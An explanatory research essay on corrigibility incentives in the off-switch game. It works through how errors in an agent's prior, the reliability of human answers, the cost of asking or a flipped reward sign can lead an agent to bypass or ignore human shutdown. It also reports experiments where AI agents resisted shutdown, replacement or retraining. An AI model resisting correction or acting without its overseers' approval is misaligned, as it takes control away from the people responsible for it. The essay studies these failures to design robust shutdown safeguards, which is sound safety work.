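# Designing corrigibility incentives that stay robust to small model errors

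## Corrigibility and the off-switch game

An AI agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not provoke them to do so. "Agent" here means any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers make mistakes when they specify an agent's goals, and they usually fix these mistakes by switching the agent off and repairing it, which works only if the agent allows it. Several designs try to give the agent an incentive to allow shutdown, and for some of them there are proofs that the incentive holds. Those proofs assume that the agent has the right model of its goal, of the human, and of what the human's answers mean.

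*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) introduced the concept of corrigibility and set four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it should tend to repair it, or at least tell someone. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so any agent it creates must also be corrigible.

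The same authors listed five conditions for the narrower problem of a shutdown button. The agent's goal should lead it to shut down when someone presses the button. The goal should give the agent no incentive to prevent the press, and none to cause it. The goal should also lead the agent to build only helpers and successors that obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should carry on with its ordinary task. They knew of no design that met all five conditions.

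The ban on causing the press may look odd. It is there because a designer can overpay for obedience. If shutting down earns the agent more than working does, the agent gains by getting its button pressed, and one way to manage that is to do something alarming on purpose. If shutting down earns too little, the agent has reason to guard the button. (Balancing the two exactly, an approach that goes by the name of utility indifference, has troubles of its own.)

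### Why an agent might resist

The standard argument that agents will resist shutdown uses expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome given that action. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility.

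Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to such an agent, being off is worth 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the switch before the task is done. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If disabling the switch reduces the agent's utility by 1, disabling it is worth 9, so the agent disables it, even though this calculation gives no value to survival itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Soares and colleagues apply the same reasoning to changes of goal. An agent that maximises one utility function does badly by that function if its programmers replace the function with another. This is true even if the agent fully understands that the programmers meant to give it the other function from the start.

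Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the general argument in three steps: staying in operation helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with such goals are likely to pursue staying in operation, so they are likely to avoid shutdown. He objects that an agent may have many goals at once. If one of them is respecting people's wishes, staying on can serve one goal and frustrate another, so we can't conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown without specifying its goals and how much each weighs.

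Thorstad makes a related reply to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley showed, under six assumptions, that an agent with influence over its shutdown button will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. Thorstad answers that a shutdown request should lower the agent's estimate of how well carrying on would go, because people rarely ask for a shutdown when all is well. The reply seems right for an agent that cares about what the humans want and treats their requests as evidence of it, though whether anyone can build such an agent is a separate question.

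Experiments suggest that current AI systems sometimes resist being shut down or changed, but how often they do so depends heavily on the situation. In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents acted against their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of episodes, in scenarios written to put pressure on them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted software tasks with a stop request whose source the agent could check. Non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% depending on the setting, though no model complied in every scenario.

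### The rules of the game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways researchers have tried to remove the incentive to resist: make the agent indifferent to interference, keep it from learning that interference is possible, make it prefer to be off, or make it uncertain about its goal while it believes that humans know the goal. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues models the last approach.

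The game has two players, a human and an agent. The agent has some action in view, and U is the utility of that action to the human. She knows U. She cannot write it down for the agent, since if she could, the designers would have programmed it in and there would be no problem to study. The agent's aim is to maximise her utility, so whatever she gets, it gets. It moves first and chooses among three options:

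- It acts without asking, and the result is worth U. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this.
- It defers: it proposes the action, waits for the human's answer and abides by it. If she approves, the action goes ahead and is worth U. If she rejects it, the agent is off and the result is worth 0.
- It switches itself off, which is worth 0.

The 0 is only a choice of scale, so that U measures how much better or worse the action is than having the agent off.

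The agent does not know U, but it has a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of U before the human answers. Her answer is evidence about U. If it rules out some values, the agent drops them and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. The resulting distribution is its posterior.

The agent gains by deferring to the human only if it believes her decision depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare her with lightning, which can also switch a machine off. Suppose a random process like this let the action through with a fixed probability p, whatever the value of U. Deferring to it would be worth p times the expected value of U, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

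This very simple model addresses whether an agent tolerates being switched off. The agent makes one decision and has one chance to ask the human. It cannot deceive the human, fail to maintain the switch or build a disobedient successor.

### The incentive to defer

The central quantity is the incentive to defer, written Δ. It is the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative, by the agent's own reckoning:

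Δ = (expected utility of deferring) − max(E[U], 0)

Here E[U], the expected value of U under the agent's prior, is the expected utility of acting immediately, and 0 is the value of switching off. The formula subtracts the larger of the two, so a positive Δ means the agent will neither bypass the human nor switch itself off unasked.

Now suppose the human always answers correctly, approving when U is zero or more and rejecting when U is negative. Then Δ is never negative, which takes five steps to prove.

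1. Split the prior at zero. Let G, the expected gain, be the probability that U is positive times the average of U in those cases. Let L, the expected loss, be the probability that U is negative times the average size of the harm in those cases.
2. An agent that acts takes the good cases and the bad ones together, so acting is worth G − L.
3. An agent that defers gets the good cases, because the human lets them through, and gets 0 in the bad ones, because she stops them. Deferring is worth G.
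4. Deferring therefore beats acting by L, and beats switching off by G.
5. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages: Δ = min(G, L). Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ cannot be either.

Δ is strictly positive when G and L both are, that is, when the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. This holds for any shape of prior and any level of confidence short of certainty. If the agent is certain the action will do no harm, L = 0 and deferring only ties with acting. A tie provides poor protection because the agent has no more reason to ask than not to.

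This is the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who note that it is related to an older result about the value of information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility, can learn without giving up any utility, and is certain to update from prior to posterior as described above can never expect to do worse by learning before choosing. The agent likewise gives up no utility to learn the sign of U from the human's answer, and it needs only the sign to choose well between acting and being off.

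### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with Rob, an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice but does not know how she would feel about the price. In the version most relevant here, Rob is fairly confident that she will be pleased, and its prior for U is uniform from −10 to 90.

Booking at once is worth the midpoint of the range, 40. If Rob defers, there is a 90% chance that Alice approves the hotel, which is then worth 45 on average, and a 10% chance that she rejects it, which is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5, so Δ is 40.5 − 40 = 0.5. The formula min(G, L) gives the same answer, since G is 40.5 and L is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

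Rob loses nothing by abiding by the answer, because its posterior after either answer favors following it. After a "yes", U is uniform from 0 to 90 with an average of 45, so Rob would want to book anyway. After a "no", U is uniform from −10 to 0 with an average of −5, so Rob would rather not book.

Russell's earlier version of the example uses a much less confident assistant, whose prior over the hotel's value to Alice is uniform from −40 to 60. Booking immediately has an expected value of only 10. Deferring has an expected value of 18, because Alice approves with probability 0.6 and the hotel is worth 30 on average when she does.

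| | Neth's confident Rob | Russell's doubtful Rob |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for U | uniform, −10 to 90 | uniform, −40 to 60 |
| Chance that Alice dislikes the hotel | 10% | 40% |
| Value of acting | 40 | 10 |
| Value of deferring | 40.5 | 18 |
| Δ | 0.5 | 8 |

Both versions of Rob defer. Alice is four times as likely to dislike the hotel in Russell's version, but the incentive to defer is sixteen times as large. This is because greater confidence shrinks L by making the bad cases both rarer and milder. For a uniform prior 100 units wide that reaches down to −x, with x no more than 50, L is x²/200. At x = 1 the incentive is 0.005, which is still positive and enough for the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same tendency with bell-shaped priors, where Δ grows as the agent becomes less certain of U and falls as the expected value of U moves away from zero in either direction.

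So confident agents have the least incentive to ask, even though they may be wrong. Suppose Alice would hate the hotel. Rob's Δ is still 0.5, because Rob calculates it from its own prior. This does little harm as long as Alice answers correctly, because Rob asks, she says no, and Rob doesn't book the hotel. The proof allows for any prior, which is a large part of its appeal, since designers who cannot write down the right goal are unlikely to write down exactly the right prior over goals.

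The nominal model is the model that the agent or its designer treats as correct. In the hotel story, it includes Rob's prior and the belief that Alice says yes exactly when the hotel is good for her. Neth's main objection is that real answers can be noisy or misleading. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about the goal would be enough to make an agent accept being switched off. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure what produces it. The agent would willingly find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist when its programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging everyone. Its programmers gave it the wrong goal, and it is uncertain only about how to achieve that goal, so it does not treat their "no" as evidence that it should stop.

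Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left model errors to future work and suggested looking for agents whose behaviour holds up across a class of human policies. Their theorem guarantees the sign of Δ under the nominal model but gives no lower bound on its size. In Neth's hotel example, Rob's incentive to ask is worth half a unit, while going ahead is worth 40. The theorem leaves open what happens to Δ if the model is slightly wrong.

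## Which model errors can remove the incentive to defer

A designer who proves that Δ is positive has proved it for the nominal model. The agent that ends up running may have a slightly different model, which can be wrong in four places:

- Its beliefs about U. The prior may make the action look more likely to please the human than it is, or less likely.
- The reliability of the human's signal. She may reject good actions or approve bad ones more often than the model allows.
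- The cost of asking. A question takes up her time and delays the work, and the model may leave this out or get it wrong.
- What it takes human utility to be. The agent may calculate U with the wrong formula, in which case it is maximising something other than her utility.

Errors in beliefs about U can't, on their own, make the agent prefer to bypass the human, but each of the other three kinds of error can, sometimes even when it is very small.

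An error removes the incentive to defer only if it enters the agent's own calculation. If Alice finds Rob's questions a nuisance and Rob doesn't know it, he keeps asking. Alice is worse off, but Rob stays corrigible.

### How large a lead deferring needs

The margin is how large an error can be before the agent's choice changes. A simple lemma shows that the margin is at least m/2 if deferring is worth at least m more than every other option under the nominal model. As long as the agent misjudges the value of each option by less than m/2, it still defers.

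1. Write D for the nominal value of deferring and A for the nominal value of any alternative, so that D is at least A + m.
2. The agent's own figure for deferring is above D − m/2.
3. Its figure for the alternative is below A + m/2.
4. Since D − m/2 is at least A + m/2, deferring still comes out ahead.

In Neth's version of the hotel example, deferring is worth 40.5 and booking is worth 40, so m is 0.5. Rob can misjudge each value by just under 0.25 and still prefer to defer. In Russell's version, where Rob is much less confident, m is 8 and he can misjudge each value by just under 4. These limits can't be raised in general. If Neth's Rob underrates deferring by 0.25 and overrates booking by 0.25, he values both at 40.25 and no longer prefers to defer. But if he misjudges only one of the two values, he can be wrong by any amount less than m.

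To apply the lemma to a wrong prior, we need to know how much errors in the probabilities can change an option's expected value. A standard measure of error in a probability distribution is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A distance of δ means you can turn one distribution into the other by moving a share δ of the probability. If an option's payoffs span a range of width w, moving that share changes its expected value by at most w × δ.

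The value of booking the hotel ranges from −10 to 90, a range of 100, so a distance of 0.0025 can shift its expected value by 0.25. The lemma alone would therefore require Rob's prior to be right to within 0.25%, which nobody could achieve for a prior over what people want. The actual requirement is much looser, because the same prior is used to calculate both the value of booking and the value of deferring, so most of the error cancels when the two are compared.

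### Why a wrong prior is not enough

Suppose, as in the earlier proof, that the human's answers are correct and asking doesn't reduce utility. Then deferring yields max(U, 0). If the hotel is worth 30 to Alice, deferring and booking both yield 30, while switching off yields 0. If it is worth −5, deferring and switching off both yield 0, while booking yields −5. Neither booking nor switching off yields more than deferring, whatever U is.

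Averaging preserves that order whatever the weights, so deferring is at least as good as either alternative under every prior, however wrong. Errors about U can shrink Δ but can't make it negative. In Neth's hotel example, 10% of Rob's probability lies on values below zero. An error that moves all of it above zero, a total variation distance of 0.1, reduces Δ to 0 and leaves Rob indifferent between asking and booking.

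The argument assumes that Alice's answer matches the sign of U, that asking her carries no penalty, and that U is her actual utility. Neth finds that if Rob allows for mistakes in Alice's answers, Rob will book without asking once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. Neth also points out that the prior then matters again, because a less confident Rob would still ask at that error rate. This makes the proof much less appealing.

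### The price of a question

Now suppose that the answers are correct but asking a question lowers utility by c, and the agent knows this. Deferring then yields max(U, 0) − c, which is less than the U from acting whenever U is positive, so the state-by-state argument fails. The incentive becomes Δ = min(G, L) − c, where G and L are the expected gain and expected loss from the earlier proof. In Neth's hotel example, Rob books without asking if c exceeds 0.5, which is about 1% of the hotel's average value to Alice when she likes it.

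When asking a question lowers the payoff slightly, Rob may still have an incentive to defer, but a small error about U can remove it. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 0.3. With the original prior, uniform from −10 to 90, Δ is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so Rob asks. If the prior shifts up by three units, to run from −7 to 93, the total variation distance is only 0.03, but L falls to 7²/200 = 0.245. That is less than 0.3, so Rob books the hotel without asking.

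In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) list free feedback among the conditions that the off-switch game's main results require. They credit this finding to Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, who also relaxed two other assumptions.

### One round, a rational human and free feedback

The off-switch game is a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, in which a human and an agent share a utility function that only the human knows. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) changed the game's assumptions one at a time, looked for an agent that stops being corrigible, and then tried to restore its corrigibility.

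They first drop the assumption that the game lasts one round. In their example, it lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The agent proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut off. The agent correctly infers that the action is bad. But 99 rounds remain and it knows nothing yet about the other action, so it does better to ignore the order, sit out the round, and propose the other action next. It does this even though the human is rational and it has understood her.

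The human can reject a proposal only by saying "shut off", so Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent on. A rational human then says "shut off" only when the agent has nothing worthwhile left to propose, so the agent gains nothing by disobeying.

After a "shut off", the agent expects 0 whether it shuts down or stays on and does nothing, so obeying has no margin over disobeying. If the agent gives any probability to the human having pressed "shut off" when "wait" would have served her better, staying on to make one more proposal is worth more than 0, as long as making a proposal carries no penalty. The repair works if and only if the human uses the two buttons exactly as the model assumes.

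Freedman and Gleave next dropped the assumption that the human is rational. For example, 10% of the time she might wrongly tell the agent to shut off. An agent that knows this may sometimes ignore her. They expect the problem to get worse in longer games, because people find it harder to judge a long conditional plan than a single action. They propose that she approve only plans in which the agent consults her again at every step, with each step small and simple enough for her to judge correctly.

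That repair relies on the third assumption, free feedback, because the number of questions now grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A household robot, for example, would ask whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. An agent that tries to save the human's time will reject such a plan and sometimes act without asking. Smaller steps make this worse because each question can prevent less harm but doesn't take proportionally less time to answer.

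Freedman and Gleave are still somewhat reassured by how their agents fail. The agents mostly pause, wait for more information or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to go ahead with an action the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and trying to define a "sufficiently corrigible" agent.

The post blamed human irrationality, but its first commenter thought the serious trouble comes from misspecification, when the agent has a wrong model of how a person's values lead to her behaviour. An agent with an exact model of her irrationality can allow for her mistakes when it interprets her answers. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) support this. When an agent inferred people's values from their behaviour, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality distorted its inferences far more than the irrationality itself did.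 For example, a short-sighted person might head for a small reward nearby because she can't see a large one further off. An agent that assumes she is far-sighted and makes occasional random mistakes will conclude that the far reward can't be worth much more to her.

The same commenter doubted that people can safely judge small steps. A person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have very little idea what she was approving. One of the post's authors shared this worry and replied that choosing the scale is an unsolved challenge, since "make paperclips" could as easily be "construct and operate a paperclip factory" or "bend this piece of wire". The author also agreed that errors in the model of the human are a severe problem. Removing them all seemed impossible, so the author leaned towards agents that tolerate such errors, perhaps by staying uncertain between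 several models of the human.

### A sign error in the reward function

The agents in those examples are at least right about what they are maximising. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines agents that are wrong about this, and their failures are severe.

In Carey's game, the human recommends an action and the agent then decides for itself what to do. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the human's preferences that only she knows. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent use 2 + 52θ instead, so it values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

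The faulty agent is as unsure of θ as the sound one and gives it the right probabilities. But it still takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In half of the cases with a faulty agent, or 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The other 95% of cases yield at most 2 each, so they add at most 1.9. Her expected result is therefore negative whatever policy she follows.

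Carey then lets her tell the agent to shut down once it is on the risky path. This makes no difference as long as the agent decides whether to obey, because the faulty agent calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth at least 2.

The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't protect her here because, as Carey explains, it relies on the agent having correct beliefs about her utility, and evidence about θ can't correct a wrong formula. The faulty agent expects no loss from the risky action, so L = 0. If it thought her answers were infallible, it would expect her to approve every time, and asking would tie with acting. But Carey's agents assume that she has a small chance, below 1%, of choosing at random. This breaks the tie in favor of acting and lets the agent explain her refusal as a mistake. Because of this assumption, Carey's claim that a wrong prior could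 cause the same trouble as a wrong sign doesn't contradict the dominance argument.

What helps is to take the decision away from the agent. Carey hard-codes the response, so that the system shuts down whenever the human tells it to, whatever its calculations favour. She can now recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path anyway. A sound agent takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty agent sets off on the risky path, receives the order and stops at 0. Her expected result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. (This holds only while the agent has no way to steer around the button.)

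In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a co-author mildly defended CIRL by saying that any method can fail if you implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. That is true, but a shutdown button is a special case. As Carey argues, its purpose is to work when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the agent's way of classifying actions all being free of critical errors.

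A safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues can miss the last of these. The agent obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted the human's choices, and keeps obeying permanently if the predictions were poor. Carey imagines an agent that can't tell a better action from a worse one and treats them as the same. The human picks the better action every time, so the agent's predictions look perfect. After the trial it performs the worse action forever, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

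Carey would rather rely on a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The agent should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even when the rest of its model is badly wrong. Carey thought such a system was feasible within CIRL but did not build one.

### Is a one-character error small?

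Carey's error replaces a minus with a plus, which is a very easy mistake to make, but its effect on utility is large. When θ is 1, the faulty agent's estimate of the risky action's utility is off by 104, and the margin lemma does not protect against errors of that size.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that comparing two reward functions number by number is a poor way to tell how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers a lot but leaves the agent's ranking of its possible policies the same. If the rewards are all tiny, flipping their sign barely changes the numbers, yet it reverses the ranking.

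Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores changes to a reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1, the maximum, when one is the exact negative of the other. According to *STARC* (2023), distances of this type are preferable because they give upper and lower bounds on an agent's worst-case loss from pursuing one reward function when the other is the true one.

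Sign errors happen in practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes one that occurred while OpenAI researchers were training a language model on human ratings. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Usually this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that kept the text close to natural language, so the output stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon produced nothing else, because each low mark now acted as a reward. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested that letting any rater stop the training would have prevented the problem, which is close to Carey's hard-coded shutdown.

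A learned reward function can become reversed without any coding error. Many developers train language models against a reward model, a network that scores outputs in place of a human judge. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that further training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain reversed such a model's preferences in seven other domains. Mistaken beliefs about the human's situation can have a similar effect. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), an agent that is badly wrong about which options a person had may mistake her choice for the worst one available and update strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

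Researchers disagree about how often small errors about people lead to large errors about their goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but their proof assumes the human deviates from the model at exactly the actions the agent happens to observe. Under a smoothness condition that rules this out, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Their experiments, some of which used real human data, were consistent with this bound.

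Skalse and Abate call that condition opaque and object that Hong and colleagues measured reward error number by number. Under their own distance measure, the standard models of human choice give no useful guarantee if the agent is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future, because the inferred reward can be at distance 0.5, almost unrelated to the true one. These are worst cases, and a typical agent may do much better, but a proof of corrigibility has to cover worst cases too. Skalse and Abate do find one exception, which is that an agent can be wrong by any amount about how noisy the person's choices are and still infer the right ranking. That result assumes the agent has seen the person's whole pattern of behaviour, whereas in the off-switch game it gets a single answer, and the noise in that answer directly affects whether asking is worthwhile.

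## How unreliable the human's answer can be

Neth gives several reasons why an agent, Rob, might doubt the answer of a human, Alice. The channel may be noisy, so that Rob mistakes Alice's "yes" for a "no". Alice may also be lying, answering strategically, or deceiving herself about what she likes. Engineers can perhaps fix a noisy channel, but people do misstate their preferences, and an agent with a good model of human psychology will know that. Neth thinks an agent designed to ignore this possibility would be badly handicapped at tasks like the board game Diplomacy, where players bluff, so nobody would want to use it for anything important.

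The signal error rate, ε, is the probability that the human's answer is the opposite of what serves her. Suppose for now that it is the same for good and bad actions. Using the expected gain G and expected loss L from before, the incentive to defer works out as follows:

1. If the action is good, she approves it with probability 1 − ε. These cases contribute (1 − ε)G.
2. If the action is bad, she approves it by mistake with probability ε. These cases subtract εL.
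3. Deferring is therefore worth (1 − ε)G − εL, which is the same as G − ε(G + L).
4. Acting is worth G − L and switching off is worth 0, so deferring beats acting by L − ε(G + L) and beats switching off by G − ε(G + L).
5. Δ is the smaller of the two: Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L).

Each extra percentage point of error lowers Δ by the same amount, and Δ reaches zero at

ε* = min(G, L) / (G + L).

If the human's error rate is above ε*, the agent expects to do better by not asking. For Neth's confident Rob, ε* is 0.5/41, or 1.2%, and Neth gets the same figure from a longer calculation using Bayes' theorem. For Russell's doubtful Rob, it is 8/26, or 31%. ε* can't exceed 50%, where the human's answer is no better than a coin toss, and it reaches 50% only if the agent expects exactly as much harm as good.

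Neth says that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero if Rob is confident enough. The table shows the formula's results for uniform priors 100 units wide.

| Prior for U | Chance that Alice dislikes the hotel | G | L | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
| −40 to 60 (Russell) | 40% | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −20 to 80 | 20% | 32 | 2 | 5.9% |
| −10 to 90 (Neth) | 10% | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
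| −5 to 95 | 5% | 45.1 | 0.125 | 0.28% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49.0 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

For confident agents, the threshold falls roughly with the square of the chance of harm. An agent that sees a 10% chance of harm can tolerate about one wrong answer in 82, while an agent that sees a 1% chance can tolerate about one in 9,800. To be 95% sure that a person's error rate is below one in 82, an observer would have to see about 245 correct answers in a row. Being equally sure that it is below one in 9,800 would take about 29,000.

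The agent's choice depends on the error rate it believes the human has. If Alice never makes a mistake but Rob thinks she is wrong 2% of the time, Rob books the hotel without asking.

### False rejections and false approvals

Alice can go wrong by rejecting a hotel she would have liked (a false rejection) or by approving one she will hate (a false approval). Call the two rates a and b. Deferring is then worth (1 − a)G − bL, and the incentive is

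Δ = min( (1 − b)L − aG, (1 − a)G − bL ).

The first term compares deferring with acting, and the second compares it with switching off. For the confident Rob the first term is smaller, so Δ = 0.5 − 40.5a − 0.5b. Rob loses a good hotel with each false rejection, and Rob thinks nearly all hotels like this one are good. Δ is therefore 81 times as sensitive to false rejections as to false approvals. A false rejection rate of 1.3% is enough to make Rob bypass Alice even if she never approves a bad hotel. False approvals alone can't make Rob bypass her, because even if she approves every bad hotel, asking her is worth as much as booking without asking.

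From a safety point of view this is the wrong way round. False approvals are the mistakes that let harm through, and a confident agent's incentive hardly registers them, while an overcautious human gives it a reason to stop asking. (For an agent that expects its action to do harm, the sensitivities swap, but that agent's alternative to asking is to switch itself off.)

Two recent studies measured how often people supervising AI agents make each kind of mistake. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposals, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The unsafe proposals often looked fine on their own. For example, the agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had said not to share. With an ordinary approval prompt, people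 approved 55.0% of the unsafe proposals and refused 8.3% of the harmless ones. With the best of the four interfaces, which showed the original restriction and explained what the action would accomplish given the earlier steps, they approved 24.2% of the unsafe proposals and refused 14.2% of the harmless ones.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated day of errands. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and refused about 5.9% of those the task required.

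Putting these rates into the formula gives the following incentives for the two versions of Rob, if Rob knows the rates:

| | False rejections | False approvals | Δ, confident Rob | Δ, doubtful Rob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 8.3% | 55.0% | −3.2 | 2.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 14.2% | 24.2% | −5.4 | 3.5 |
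| Yan, approval of every action | 5.9% | 40.3% | −2.1 | 3.7 |

With perfect answers, both versions of Rob ask. At the error rates from the studies, the doubtful Rob still asks but the confident Rob never does. With the better interface, people catch many more unsafe proposals but also refuse slightly more harmless ones. This makes asking more valuable to the doubtful Rob and less valuable to the confident Rob, for whom the extra refusals outweigh the extra catches. On these numbers, the better interface strengthens the incentive to ask only if G is less than about 5.3 times L.

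These rates are only a rough guide to ε. The studies marked answers against a stated restriction or an assigned task, but in the off-switch game, somebody who refuses a required action because she doesn't want it has made no mistake. The rise in refusals between the two interfaces is only seven decisions out of 120, which could be chance. Still, the lowest of the three measured refusal rates, 5.9% from Yan, is nearly five times what the confident Rob can tolerate.

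Wängberg and colleagues had derived the general version of this comparison in 2017. They showed that the agent's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that U is at least zero, the average of U when it is and when it isn't, and the probability that the human answers correctly in each case. The prior can have any shape. In the notation used here, the agent prefers acting to deferring when aG is greater than (1 − b)L. (The test as Wängberg and colleagues print it contains a slip, and no agent could ever pass it, but the correct version follows from the expected values in their proof.)

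The claim that the result covers any pattern of human error is a bit too strong. Five numbers suffice only if the human is as likely to reject a wonderful action as a barely acceptable one, and as likely to approve a terrible action as a slightly bad one. If her mistakes depend on how much is at stake, *a* must be the share of the expected gain lost to her false rejections, and *b* the share of the expected loss that her false approvals allow. With that change, the formula holds for any pattern of error.

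### Small errors together

If Alice always answers correctly, deferring to her is at least as good as acting, whatever the value of U, so a wrong prior alone can't make Rob bypass her. But when she can make mistakes, Rob does better to book a good hotel directly than to risk her wrongly rejecting it, so his choice depends on how likely he thinks the hotel is to be good.

Suppose ε is 1%, which is under the 1.2% threshold. Δ is then 0.5 − 0.01 × 41 = 0.09, less than a fifth of its original value. Now suppose Rob's prior is also slightly wrong, with 0.9% of the probability moved from the worst outcomes, near −10, to the best, at 90. L falls from 0.5 to about 0.414 and G rises from 40.5 to 41.31. Δ becomes 0.99 × 0.414 − 0.01 × 41.31, which is slightly below zero, so Rob books without asking. If the human's answers were perfect, an error in the prior more than ten times as large would only have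 produced a tie. With ε at 1% and the original prior, Rob would also book without asking if asking lowered the payoff by 0.1.

The exact figures are calculated from Neth's example and mean little outside it, but the same problem will arise in any design where several small errors reduce the same small advantage of deferring. Checking that each error is tolerable on its own therefore doesn't show that the agent will defer.

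### Mistakes about close calls

People are probably more likely to get a decision wrong when little hangs on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a noisily rational human, who approves an action of utility U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how noisy the human's answers are. They become perfectly reliable as β approaches zero, and get closer to a coin toss as β grows without limit. With β = 5, she approves an action worth −5 about 27% of the time, but one worth −20 less than 2% of the time.

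For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

C is the event that the human corrects the agent by overriding what it would have done on its own best guess. A correction is a rejection if μ is positive, because the agent would have acted, and an approval if μ is negative. The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is the value the agent would lose on average if corrections came at random.

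The first term is the value of the information in her answer. π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely she is to approve when U is slightly higher, and E[π′(U)] is the average slope over the agent's prior. If her approval doesn't depend on U, the slope is zero and asking can't help. Otherwise, asking is worth more the less the agent knows about U, which is why the average slope is multiplied by σ².

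In the proof, the value of deferring is the expected value of U × π(U). Because U is Gaussian, this equals μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π′(U)]. Subtracting the value of the best alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, reduces the μ terms to −|μ| Pr(C) in both cases.

An agent with μ = 0, which has no idea whether its action will do more good than harm, therefore has an incentive to ask however noisy the human is, as long as her approvals go up at all, on average, as U goes up. If they go down on average, the agent never has that incentive. For the noisily rational human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the average slope of her approval probability π with respect to U is E[π(1 − π)]/β. This slope is small if β is large or if she gives nearly the same answer whatever the agent proposes.

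Mistakes do much less damage to the incentive when they mostly concern low-stakes actions than when they are spread evenly. For an agent whose prior has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, the incentive survives evenly spread mistakes only up to an error rate of ε* = 0.42%. If the human instead judges each action by its true utility plus Gaussian noise, most of her mistakes concern actions that hardly matter either way. The incentive then lasts until the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.3, at which point she is wrong in about 2.4% of cases, nearly six times as many.

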